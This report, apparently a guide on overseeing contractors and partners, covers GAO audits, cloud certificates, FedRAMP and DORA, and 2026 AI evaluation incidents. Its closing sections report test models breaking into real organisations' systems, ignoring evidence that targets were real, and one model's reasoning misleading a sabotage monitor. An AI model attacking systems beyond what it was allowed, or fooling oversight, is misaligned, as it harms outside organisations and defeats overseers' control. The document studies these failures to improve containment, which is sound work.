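An ordinary user of OSHA's website would have had even more trouble, because the site offered no search by either number. The analysts searched for 66 company names and for 18 of them could not tell whether an inspection had taken place. One search returned 34 inspections, none under the exact company name.

OSHA had left the number fields optional. Its officials said inspectors often deal with a foreman who doesn't know the company's number. They also worried that a compulsory field could stop them from closing a record within the six months the law allows for a citation. But they acknowledged staff could add a number later.

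Even a perfect match would leave gaps. A company with no inspections might be safe or might have escaped attention, since inspectors concentrate on hazardous workplaces and respond to accidents and complaints. The data didn't show whether a violation happened on a defence contract, and GAO's count left out citations issued only to subcontractors. A violation on other work can still be relevant. One contracting official didn't know that OSHA had cited a Navy contractor for commercial work at its shipyard, so he couldn't consider whether the same problem might affect the Navy's work.

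The Department of Defense told its contracting officers about OSHA's website in July 2019. It also looked into extending safety ratings beyond construction contracts, but concluded in 2020 that new requirements would go against the deregulatory policy of the time. OSHA told its inspectors to make every reasonable effort to collect tax numbers. According to GAO, OSHA considered this sufficient and had not explored requiring the numbers or making them searchable.

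A lead organisation can avoid much of this work by adding each contractor's legal name, registration numbers, former names, subsidiaries and site addresses to its plan register. It can also copy a rule from the US Army Corps of Engineers, whose safety manual requires contractors to report any inspection by a regulator immediately and hand over any resulting citations. It can then use the public record to check the contractor's honesty, because an unreported citation is a bad sign whatever it was for.

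Regulators may have no file on an evaluation partner. The AI developer would then have to use other outside data, such as the cloud provider's network logs or complaints from people whose computers a test has reached.

### Overseeing lower-priority contractors remotely

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency has to decide how much to rely on contractors at many more sites. It oversees more than 12,500 sites cleared for classified information. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that the agency completed 4,634 security reviews in fiscal year 2025, with 479 staff working on industrial security. The agency documented 815 security violations, breaches of the rules that could expose classified information. Contractors themselves reported most of these, often after classified information turned up on an unclassified system.

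The agency also had 1,032 open vulnerabilities in September 2025, which are weaknesses in contractors' security that could let someone obtain classified information. Agency staff identify them during reviews. A contractor can report a leak it notices, but it may need an outsider to see that its training or procedures make another leak likely.

These reviews often happen late. The agency conducts less than 40 percent of the inspections it is supposed to, according to GAO. The agency's officials said that for every year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities. The agency has been asking for more staff, so it may have an interest in a high figure, but regional staff also told GAO that long gaps between reviews increase the risk.

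The agency set up the National Access Elsewhere Security Oversight Center in 2019 to free its regional staff for more complex sites. The centre oversees about 5,000 sites, or 40 percent of the total, that keep no classified material and run no classified computer systems. Employees at these companies use classified information at government premises or at other contractors' sites. In June 2025 the centre had 11 civil servants and 47 contractors, or one person for every 86 sites.

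GAO held 12 focus groups with regional staff, and participants in all 12 criticised the centre. They complained that it had too few people, answered contractors slowly or with stock replies, and did little to reduce risk. The centre's leaders agreed that it was understaffed and said that it received new tasks every year without the resources for them. It also gets less administrative and computer support than the field offices because it belongs to a different directorate. The centre counts outputs such as monitoring alerts, but its leaders find it difficult to measure whether security has improved and, like DOE's cleanup office, have no clear definition of success.

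The focus groups may overstate the centre's problems, because GAO counted a theme if even one person in a group raised it, and regional staff may mostly see the centre's sites after something has gone wrong. Still, the centre's leaders confirmed several of the complaints.

The centre appears to work almost entirely remotely. It monitors its sites from a distance and did 100 remote security reviews in fiscal year 2025. It planned 800 to 1,200 for fiscal year 2026, with eight people on loan from the regions. Even at that rate, reviewing 5,000 sites would take roughly four to six years, but the Department of Defense's guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months.

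How much a remote review misses is uncertain. Participants in eight of the focus groups considered visits critical, and one estimated that they reveal 90 percent of deviations from the rules. Another recalled that when visits resumed after the pandemic, staff found many unfinished tasks, including software updates. But remote reviews may suit the centre's sites better than most, because these sites hold no classified material to inspect. Across all sites, about 71 percent of open vulnerabilities concern procedures, training, decisions about who may see classified information, and reporting. A reviewer could check much of that through documents and phone calls.

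The best way to check the remote reviews is to visit a few randomly chosen sites soon after their reviews and count the problems the reviewers missed. The AI developer could do this for its 33 Class 3 plans by spending a day at each of three sites every year. If the visitors find serious problems the reviewers missed, the developer should move some of its effort from reading plans to visiting sites.

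GAO recommended that the agency assess the centre's staffing, goals and place in the organisation. It also recommended better tools for regional staff, a plan for addressing the staff shortage, and more user involvement in a new computer system. The Department of Defense agreed with all four recommendations. In 2023 the agency had asked for several hundred more field staff, but by September 2025 the department had not approved any of the proposals, saying the agency had not supplied enough data to justify them.

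### Putting consequences in the contract

At the three nuclear cleanup sites, GAO found that DOE had not used its contracts to hold contractors accountable for their assurance systems. At Idaho, DOE assessed the system as one part of broader categories such as quality and management. The fees for those categories were worth between $1 million and $5.2 million a year, on a contract that averaged about $430 million a year. At Los Alamos, the management category was worth about $278,000 in fiscal year 2022, when the contractor was receiving about $219 million a year. In fiscal year 2023, Los Alamos officials listed better participation in the assurance system as a strength, although the contractor's own review that year found that managers had not adequately embraced it.

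Hanford relied on annual performance ratings, but neither its contracting officer nor the contractor could recall the assurance system ever leading to a lower rating. Officials said a new fee for fiscal year 2025 covered the system, but GAO found that the fee's wording did not mention it.

Larger penalties could make matters worse if the lead organisation imposes them for each problem a contractor reports. The contractor would then report fewer problems, and officials told GAO that contractors already have an interest in presenting favourable figures. It is better to penalise concealment, rankings that are clearly too low, and closing issues without correcting them. The contractor should lose nothing for reporting a problem promptly, although it still has to fix it.

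Some DOE contracts have clauses on business systems that offer a useful model. The clauses define an acceptable system and let officials withhold payment if a shortcoming prevents them from relying on the system's information. The AI developer could similarly withhold 2 percent of each payment to its data-centre contractor until the contractor's assurance system meets the agreed criteria. If a partner won't accept such a clause, the developer can check that partner more often or send it less work.

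GAO made four recommendations, and DOE agreed to all of them in a letter dated 3 August 2026. GAO printed the letter, including its target dates.

| Recommendation | Department's target |
|---|---|
| Define effectiveness and evaluate systems against measurable criteria | Develop the process in 2026 and put it into use by the end of 2027 |
| Document how it will use information from assurance systems, with standard terms and measures | Develop the process in 2026 and put it into use by the end of 2027 |
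| Schedule and carry out assessments of field offices' oversight | End of 2028 |
| Set expectations and consequences in contracts | End of 2026 |

GAO lists all four as open. The department plans to finish its work on contracts a year before the new criteria are fully in use, although GAO notes that contract terms depend partly on those criteria. The department promised only to review its options for contracts and identify appropriate changes, so it could meet its deadline without changing any contracts. Headquarters has not carried out a schedule for assessing field offices since 2020 and might not complete the new assessments until the end of 2028.

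## Checking cloud providers through certificates, shared audits and supervisors

The invented AI developer can withhold money from its data-centre contractor, but its cloud provider has thousands of other customers and little reason to accept a clause allowing that. The provider also admits no visitors, and a visit might reveal less than the developer hopes, because much of what protects a customer's data is software that controls who can read it, which visitors can't see by looking at the servers. Customers therefore depend mostly on an auditor hired by the provider, on audits shared with other customers, or on a public supervisor.

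### How customer and provider divide the work

A cloud provider is responsible for only part of a customer's security. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) explains that the provider's share depends on the kind of service.

| Kind of service | The provider manages | The customer manages |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Servers, storage and network equipment | Operating system, programming tools and applications |
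| Platform | All of that, plus the operating system and tools | The applications it builds |
| Software | All of that, plus the applications | Its own accounts, settings and data |

With all three, the customer decides who gets an account and what each account may do. If an engineer at the AI developer makes a storage folder public by mistake, strangers can read it even though the provider's controls are all working and its certificate is still valid.

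The provider and the customer share some tasks. For instance, the provider may offer a second login step, but the customer has to turn it on. The customer should list these shared tasks and name the person responsible for its part of each.

### Reading an auditor's report

The usual report is a SOC 2, like the AWS one. For a Type 1 SOC 2, the auditor judges whether the controls are well designed on one date. For a Type 2, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or 12 months, so only Type 2 gives any evidence that staff follow the provider's plan.

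The reader should start with the auditor's opinion. A "qualified" opinion means the auditor found a problem serious enough to mention at the front. The reader should then check the lists of services and sites, because the audit may not cover everything the provider sells. Large providers often launch services, and a new one may wait a year for its first audit.

The period matters because the report is already old when it arrives. If the period ended in March and the customer reads the report in November, nobody outside the provider has vouched for the last seven months. Providers often fill the gap with a "bridge letter" declaring that nothing important has changed, which the customer should treat as an attestation.

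Exceptions are cases in which a control failed the auditor's test. If the auditor samples 25 software changes and finds three without a second approver, the sample's failure rate is 12 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent. A sample with no failures isn't conclusive either, because a control that fails 11 percent of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of passing in all 25 randomly chosen cases. The provider's reply to each exception is also worth reading, since a specific correction with a date is more convincing than a promise to remind staff.

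Two other parts of the report are easy to skip. Auditors often use the carve-out method, which excludes the provider's own suppliers, such as the company that owns the building. The customer then needs a separate report on each supplier that matters. The report also lists the controls that the auditor assumed the customer would carry out. If the customer hasn't carried them out, the auditor's conclusion doesn't apply to the customer's use of the service.

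### A valid certificate that covers eight services out of 12

Suppose the AI developer uses 12 of its provider's services. In November 2026, the developer's infrastructure engineer reads a valid Type 2 report with a favourable opinion, covering the year to 31 March 2026, and goes through it question by question.

| Question | Services left | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer use it? | 12 | |
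| Does the report name it? | 8 | Training scheduler, fast file store, log search, email |
| Did the auditor cover the site where it runs? | 7 | Backup, which runs in a building that opened in May 2026 |
| Is it free of exceptions that matter here? | 6 | Database, because of the unapproved changes |
| Has the developer carried out its own controls? | 4 | Key management and networking |

The developer has reasonable evidence for four of the 12 services, but someone who checked only that the certificate was valid would have approved all 12. The last two are the easiest to fix because the developer only has to correct its own settings.

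Which services the audit leaves out still matters more than how many. The email service sends meeting reminders, so the developer can ignore it. But the fast file store holds the weights of unreleased models, and the training scheduler has permission to start machines and read files in several of the audited services. A flaw in the scheduler could expose data in those services that looked well protected.

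The engineer should first ask whether another report covers the missing services, because providers often have several. If not, the developer can move the weights to audited storage, reduce the scheduler's permissions, or ask the provider to include both services in the next audit. Moving the weights may slow training. If the developer leaves them where they are, the register should record that no outsider has checked the file store, who accepted that risk, and until when.

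### How FedRAMP lets agencies share one assessment

The US government doesn't want every agency to repeat this work. In 2011 it set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs. The idea is that an assessor examines a cloud service once and many agencies reuse the result. In the original process, which is still in use, this works as follows:

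1. The provider writes a security plan that describes its controls, and a summary that assigns each control to the provider, the agency or both.
2. An independent assessor tests the provider's controls and reports the results.
3. The provider lists its open weaknesses, with a remedy and a planned date for each.
4. An official at the agency reads these documents, decides whether the risk is acceptable and signs a letter authorising the service.
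5. The agency sends a copy of the letter to the FedRAMP office, which can then warn it if the provider has an incident or loses its approval.

Monitoring continues after approval. Under the original process, the provider updates its list of weaknesses every month and shares it along with security scan results, and the most important controls need retesting at least once a year. If a provider runs its own scans, FedRAMP requires the assessor to watch them or verify the results in some other way.

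The list of open weaknesses is the easiest part of this process for a lead organisation outside government to copy. FedRAMP's *CSP POAM Template Completion Guide* requires the provider to name each known weakness and describe its planned response. An empty list is a reason to ask the provider questions, as with a contractor's log of issues. The customer can also compare two successive lists to see whether the provider is fixing anything.

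### What GAO found in 2019

For its 2019 audit, GAO surveyed the 24 largest federal agencies, all of which replied, and 83 cloud providers, of which 47 replied. It also examined the documents for 10 systems at four agencies: the health department, GSA, the Environmental Protection Agency and the US Agency for International Development. These samples don't support conclusions about all agencies or providers.

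Agencies increased their FedRAMP authorisations from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019. But 15 of the 24 agencies also used cloud services that had not gone through the programme, although it had been compulsory since 2014. One agency reported 90 of these services and the other 14 reported 157 between them. The White House budget office, which had made FedRAMP compulsory, did not collect data on services outside it. Some agencies told GAO that no approved provider met their needs, or that the process was too expensive for providers with few government customers.

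The 10 sets of documents had a revealing pattern.

| What GAO looked for | Systems that fully met it |
|---|---|
| Summary of who is responsible for each control | 10 of 10 |
| Security plan with all the required information | 1 of 10 |
| Test results for all the sampled controls that were the agency's job | 3 of 10 |
| List of open weaknesses with all the required information | 0 of 9 |
| Letter authorising the cloud service | 5 of 10 |
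| Copy of that letter sent to the FedRAMP office | 3 of 10 |

The tenth system had no open weaknesses on its list. Most of these documents concern the agency's own share of the work. The agencies had a clear statement of their responsibilities for every system, but often failed to document or test what they had done to meet them. At GSA, which runs FedRAMP, one system's report lacked results for 17 controls. The controls may have been in place, but the official who signed the authorisation couldn't have known whether they were.

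The agencies had some excuses. They could see a provider's documents for only 30 days at a time, although they could renew access by email. They also complained that downloads were limited and that confidentiality agreements stopped them from sharing their reviews.

Still, 22 of the 23 agencies that answered a question about FedRAMP's independent assessments found them useful. Eleven agencies thought FedRAMP had made their data more secure, 10 saw no change and one considered its data less secure because it had lost control and insight. These are the agencies' opinions, and GAO did not measure how secure the data was.

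### What has changed since then

GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) reports that FedRAMP authorisations at the 24 agencies rose by about another 60 percent between July 2019 and April 2023. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2022, and the budget office issued new rules for it in July 2024.

GAO made 25 recommendations in the 2019 audit and has confirmed that agencies carried out 20 of them. It last updated its entries for the other five in 2023 and 2024. One of these five was that the budget office should monitor agencies' use of services outside FedRAMP. In March 2024 the budget office said it was working on this, but it had given GAO no evidence or dates.

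Agencies still struggle with their half of the work. For GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), auditors examined two cloud systems at each of four other agencies. The Department of Transportation did everything that GAO looked for on both of its systems, so the standard was achievable. The results for all eight systems were weaker:

- Agencies fully monitored three. The State Department could not show that it had reviewed the provider's security reports for one system, and said that the responsible teams had moved in a reorganisation.
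- Agencies had complete procedures for incidents on three. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that a provider had tested its response in October 2025, but gave GAO no evidence of the test.
- Agencies had agreements with measurable and enforceable performance levels for five. For another, Veterans Affairs pointed GAO to websites with general terms.

GAO again chose a small sample that can't represent the whole government. But the 2019 and 2026 audits examined different agencies and found the same weakness, which suggests that a good certificate doesn't ensure that customers read the reports that come with it.

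### The 20x redesign

GSA announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. It aims to replace much of the written description with automated checks whose results a computer can read, and to cut approval times by up to half. FedRAMP (2025) expected to open the new route for low-risk and moderate-risk services by the end of March 2026. The route opened about five months late. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), applications for Classes B and C, which broadly replace those two levels, opened on 31 August. On 2 November FedRAMP announced the first full Class C certification under the new system.

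FedRAMP (2026) limits how old evidence can be. A provider applying for Class C must have checked its own documents within the past seven days, and an independent assessor must have finished the assessment within the past three months. If the assessment is between three and nine months old, the assessor may limit the review to what has changed. The provider must also have at least two automated ways of checking each of FedRAMP's security indicators. It must apply in its own name, and it remains accountable for the accuracy of its documents even if a consultant wrote them.

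Customers can now see more without asking. FedRAMP's public website shows which of a provider's services are certified, which outside suppliers those services use, and whether those suppliers are also certified. An agency in the AI developer's position could find its four missing services in a few minutes. The website also shows whether a provider is working through a corrective action plan.

FedRAMP is replacing monthly submissions with a shared report and a review every quarter. Agencies may be more likely to read four reports a year than 12, but a customer that relies only on the reports could learn of a problem two months later than before. The automated checks should help if someone responds when one fails.

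FedRAMP also proposed a temporary shortcut to its lowest level for services that have already passed another outside audit, such as a SOC 2 Type 2. Applicants would have to hand over the full audit materials, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process*. This condition is sensible because a certificate based on another certificate would miss everything the first one left out.

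The new rules become compulsory on 1 January 2027, with a grace period for some existing services, and FedRAMP will stop taking new applications under the old system on 11 June 2027. The first full Class C certification is only weeks old, so it is too early to know whether 20x finds more problems or only finds the same ones faster.

### Sharing an audit with other customers

FedRAMP's assessors work under contract to the provider. Customers can instead audit a supplier jointly, using their own staff. American nuclear utilities have done this since 1989 through NUPIC, the Nuclear Procurement Issues Corporation. Many of them buy pumps, valves and electrical parts from the same suppliers, and each must check that a supplier's quality system meets the nuclear rules. One utility leads the audit, other members supply auditors and technical specialists, and all members can use the report.

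Each utility remains responsible for its own purchases, so it has to read the report and decide whether the audit covered the parts it buys and how it will use them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US nuclear regulator, also sends staff to observe some of the audits, which gives the utilities an outside check on their auditors.

European financial firms have adapted the idea to cloud providers. The best-known example is the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, whose banks, insurers and other members have together audited large providers, including Google Cloud. A provider may accept one joint visit when it would refuse 30 separate ones, and the group can ask harder questions than any small member could alone.

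A joint audit can save customers a lot of time. If 30 customers each spent 40 working days on their own audit, the total would be 1,200 days. A thorough joint audit of 150 days would take five days from each customer. The AI developer has 189 spare days a year, so it could join one.

A joint audit has two drawbacks. The members have to agree on its scope, so a question that matters to only one of them may be left out. An AI developer in a group of banks, for example, would probably be the only member asking who can copy model weights. The members also share the auditors' mistakes. When 30 firms audit separately, one may find a problem that another missed, but a problem missed by a joint team leaves all 30 falsely reassured. Members can reduce this risk by changing the team between audits and setting aside a few days for their own checks.

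### When a European bank may rely on a certificate

The European Banking Authority, which helps to set common rules for EU banks, allows them to use both pooled audits and certificates. But for critical or important functions, its 2019 guidelines on outsourcing tell banks not to rely solely on certificates over time. A bank may use a certificate or an auditor's report only if it:

- is satisfied with the audit plan
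- makes sure that the audit covers the systems and key controls that the bank itself has identified
- assesses each report thoroughly and checks that it isn't obsolete
- makes sure that future reports will still cover the key systems
- is satisfied that the auditor is competent
- is satisfied that the auditor used recognised standards and tested whether the controls worked
- has a contractual right to ask for a wider scope
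- keeps a contractual right to carry out its own audit

British banks face similar expectations from the PRA. DORA has covered cloud services to EU financial firms since January 2025, and its detailed rules contain similar conditions. The two contractual rights make the other conditions enforceable. A bank that finds four services missing can ask the provider to add them, and can send its own auditors if the provider refuses. Without these rights, the AI developer can only make the request or switch providers.

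### Supervisors who examine the provider directly

DORA also lets public supervisors examine the largest providers directly. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities use registers kept by financial firms to identify providers that many firms depend on and would find hard to replace. In November 2025 they named the first 19 critical providers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

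One of the three authorities leads oversight of each provider. It can demand documents, investigate, inspect premises and recommend changes. The provider then has 60 days to say that it will follow the recommendations or explain why it won't. If the provider withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the authority can impose a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

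The recommendations are not binding. The main pressure on a provider comes through its customers, because national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of a service. This is a far stronger threat than any single customer could make, but carrying it out would be so disruptive that supervisors will probably do so very rarely.

A supervisor can see things that no customer can, such as how several services depend on the same hidden system. But it looks for risks to the financial system and may have no interest in a service that only AI developers use. Customers are also unlikely to see its detailed findings. The AI developer may benefit from any improvements the provider makes as a result, but it can't enter "supervised under DORA" in its register as evidence about its own file store.

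### AI model weights on a partner's machines

AI developers that rent computers have to trust the provider with their model weights, and anyone who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. A developer's safety policy should therefore make clear how it applies to machines that somebody else owns.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to document how its models would meet the security standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". This requirement extended the standard to partners' machines, but did not settle whether Anthropic had to defend against attacks by the provider's own staff. That question led to a public dispute in late 2025.

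Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that model weights can be no safer than the company that hosts them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and Habryka took this to include teams at its own cloud providers. He thought Anthropic was unlikely to be able to withstand those teams and concluded that it was probably breaking its policy.

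An Anthropic employee replied that the policy did not cover this threat. It excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The employee also doubted that cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners with their executives' approval. Another participant said that, as he understood it, the weights run inside locked-down hardware that receives the keys only when needed, in buildings already designed to limit what staff can do. He asked why it should matter which company employed those staff.

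Habryka inferred that Anthropic counted its providers' employees as insiders and their executives as sophisticated insiders. He called this an extreme stretch of the word "insider", which he took to mean Anthropic's employees or at most its contractors. By his count, the policy would then not cover protection against hundreds of people, some at companies with interests that conflict with Anthropic's. But he accepted that the reading was "not wholly inconsistent". He also offered a two-to-one bet on what an independent expert would say about Anthropic's defences.

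Habryka's first premise is too strong if the hardware prevents the provider's staff from reading the weights. Whether it would stop people who control the building and have their employer's support is a technical question that the policy's wording can't settle. A SOC 2 report probably can't either, because the auditor tests the provider's normal controls on its staff, not what would happen if senior managers ordered staff to bypass them. Habryka has the better case on the wording, because few readers would guess that "insider" includes another company's executives, and a safety policy that outsiders are meant to rely on should say so.

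Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the new version the policy's most significant update yet. It drops Anthropic's commitment to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place. Anyone who relied on the 2025 wording therefore has to read the policy again.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more general. Its security controls include giving people only the access they need, securing the software supply chain and using independent auditors. It does not specify how these controls apply to a cloud partner's employees.

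The invented developer can avoid the same argument by stating in its own policy whether the provider's staff count as insiders. It should ask the provider how many people could reach the machines that hold its weights, whether any of them could do so alone, who controls the encryption keys, and whether the developer would see a record of each access. If the provider won't answer, the developer could, with the provider's consent, pay an independent tester to try to extract a dummy file from the same kind of machine.

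## Checking the test environments of AI evaluation partners

An evaluation partner may have to stop a model from reaching outside systems, because some of its tests measure how well the model can break into computers. In 2026 one such partner, Irregular, failed to do this for four customers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Their models got into the systems of real organisations during tests that should have had no internet connection.

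Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, is a start-up that tests models for security risks before their release. It was a fairly prominent choice. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* (2026) reports that investors had valued it at $450 million the year before.

In the tests that went wrong, the model had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional scenario, such as a made-up company's network. Developers switch off some of a model's usual safeguards for these tests to learn what it could do without them, so the network around the model has to provide the protection instead.

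### What the companies disclosed

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during an internal test. That test didn't involve Irregular and failed for a different reason. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, as it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, involving six of 141,006 test runs. Four of the six attacked the same organisation and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

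Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. The AI agent it had used to search its transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run, had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that had agreed to investigate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

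The other three developers disclosed less. OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had broken into a real website and operated it using credentials the model had found. Meta confirmed that its model had exploited a weakness in another company's service, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Google confirmed three break-ins only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

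| Developer | When the tests took place | Outside organisations reached | How the developer learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, then April or later | Three, plus those in the January incident | Its own review | 30 July, and September for the January incident |
| OpenAI | Not disclosed | One | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Not disclosed | One | Not disclosed | By 6 August |
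| Google | May | Three | Not disclosed | 18 September |

These figures add up to eight organisations, plus those in the January incident. The real total could be lower, because Irregular says different models attacked the same domain, or higher, because it has not published a count.

Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google said it had not disclosed its cases earlier because it considered the break-ins harmless and the model had stopped by itself each time. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google also said its safety checks had worked as intended.

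The second reason is weak, because a containment plan has to work even if the model doesn't stop, and this one stopped only after it had entered a real company's systems. Stopping may also have been partly luck. One of Anthropic's models stopped too, but when researchers restarted that run from earlier points, it kept attacking in most of the repeats. Google's model may be more reliable, but three good outcomes aren't enough to show that.

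### What each side believed about internet access

Anthropic blames the open connection on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular over internet access, but it also describes a misconfiguration that neither company knew about, which is a different failure of planning.

If there was a misunderstanding, Irregular may have thought internet access was part of the test while Anthropic thought it wasn't. The machines would then have worked as one side intended. Writing down the setup and having both companies read it would probably have exposed the disagreement.

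If someone simply chose the wrong setting, both companies may have agreed on isolation and documented it correctly. Reading the documents would not have revealed the problem, so someone had to try the connection to find it.

Irregular's account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, supports both explanations. It calls the access unintentional, but also argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and promises clearer documents to prevent "future misunderstandings". OpenAI and Meta mention only a misconfiguration. The contracts might help settle the question, but ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* notes that their terms are not public. Until more is known, a developer should guard against both failures.

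The containment plan is the natural place to record what the two sides have agreed. For each test scenario, it should state whether the machines may reach the internet, which addresses they may reach, who controls the setting and when someone last tested it.

In Anthropic's case the assumption did appear in writing, in the task prompt, which told the model it had no internet access. But a prompt can't block a network connection, and nobody had checked the assumption well enough.

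Telling the model "You do not have internet access" may have made things worse. Once the connection was open, the statement was false, and it gave the model a reason to treat real computers as part of the exercise. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic now asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead, which still applies if somebody has left the connection open.

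A better prompt would have helped some models more than others. Anthropic first thought its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the targets were real. When researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, but Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Clear limits in the prompt are therefore useful, but only in addition to a closed network.

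Both companies should have tested the connection. Irregular could have done so most easily because it controlled the environment. Anthropic should have done so because it was the lead organisation and had supplied a model without its usual safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that measures on both sides could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet before the tests and reading the logs more closely. It says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This seems the right approach for any lead organisation, since it can't know how carefully a partner will do its part.

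### Why one fault reached several customers

Like most testing firms, Irregular reused its work. Its engineers wrote a scenario about a malicious employee at a medium-sized company and gave the company a name they believed to be fictional, but the name matched a real domain. Irregular ran the scenario for several customers with the internet connection open, so each customer's model had an opportunity to attack the domain's owner.

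To each customer, this would have looked like a private arrangement with one partner. Four developers could each keep a careful plan register without knowing that their plans depended on the same scenario and network settings. As with a joint audit, sharing saves effort but also spreads mistakes, although members of an ordinary joint audit know who else is relying on the work.

Irregular passed the warning on quickly, telling OpenAI two days after Anthropic contacted it. According to ETV Bharat, Irregular says it told all affected developers in late July. But nobody had given a warning in the six months between Anthropic's January incident and its July review.

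The companies disagree about how far the fault extended. Irregular says the public disclosures all trace back to one scenario and are "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic reported that each of its first three incidents had a different fictional scenario. Only one involved the matching name. In another, software the model had published ran on 15 outside systems. In the third, the model looked for other targets and got into an unrelated company.

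Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. He was speaking to the cybersecurity news site The Record for *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*. The distinction also affects the repair. Irregular could remove a fault in one scenario by disabling that scenario, but if several scenarios had an open connection, customers need to review every run that used any of them.

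Woodward also found that Irregular's account gives three explanations for the matching name. Irregular blames human oversight, but adds that the real domain was not widely known, and elsewhere warns that someone may register a matching domain after engineers have written a scenario. Each explanation needs a different remedy. Checking names again before every run would catch a newly registered domain, but it won't help much if engineers repeat a poor search.

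Even a perfect name check would have prevented only some of the break-ins, but a closed network would probably have prevented all of them. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

### Why nobody noticed for months

The open connection was probably there in every run that used the faulty setting, but it rarely led to a break-in. Six bad runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The 141,006 runs include tests unrelated to Irregular, so the rate in Irregular's own tests may have been higher. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

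Sampling is a poor way to find something so rare. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 5 percent sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 26 percent chance of including at least one of the six bad ones, and a 1 percent sample would have had about a 6 percent chance.

Anyone who had tried to open an outside web page from one of the faulty machines would probably have found the problem on the first try. A developer should therefore look for the unsafe condition, which is common and easy to test for, as well as the harm it might cause.

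Irregular argues that hacking tests are difficult to monitor live. The model is supposed to behave like an attacker, so ordinary security software raises an alarm at almost everything it does. The serious actions also tended to come late, after hundreds of steps.

This argument is good on judging what a model is doing, but less convincing on noticing where it is doing it. In a test that should have no internet access, any contact with an outside address is wrong, whatever its purpose. A simple alarm on outgoing connections would have worked without having to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record more bluntly that Irregular should have solved this problem before offering its services.

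The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there would have been time to respond. Anthropic also found that monitors that check a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that nothing was real misled the monitor too. An alarm that checks only addresses isn't affected by the model's reasoning.

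A test by the UK's AI Security Institute gives some idea of what monitoring can achieve. The institute deliberately gave models internet access so that they could fetch tools. OpenAI reports that the test began on 25 July and that security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July. Three days is still a long time, but it is much shorter than six months. The institute contained the activity within about an hour and found 19 unsanctioned actions by models from two developers.

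The gap in that test was in its scope, not its network settings. The prompt listed the networks the models could attack and several systems they couldn't, but it had no rules for using the open internet. A test that deliberately allows internet access therefore needs a more detailed plan than one that forbids it.

### What the public record leaves unknown

Irregular published its account on 14 August, the date given in The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). It left several questions open, and later disclosures have answered few of them:

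- **How many incidents there were.** Irregular writes of "a handful" of cases and gives no total.
- **How the connection came to be open, and for how long.** Anthropic's January incident suggests at least six months, but the connection may have been open only some of the time.
- **When Google knew.** Its break-ins happened in May. If Google noticed them then, an early warning to Irregular might have protected other customers. If it learned of them in July, it had the same blind spot as the others.
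- **What happened in Meta's case.** Claims Journal cites a report in The Information that the model altered the other company's internal environment. ComplexDiscovery notes that Meta has not confirmed this or published a full report.
- **Whether the repairs work.** Irregular said in early August that it had no "current open issues", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), but a week later its audit was still going on.
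- **What regulators know.** In August The Record found no public statement from Irregular or its customers on whether they had told any regulator. Google has since said that it notified authorities, without naming them in the reports.

The Record also wrote that Irregular had not said whether anyone had told the affected organisations. Irregular says in its published account that it made sure they were told, but does not say who told them or when.

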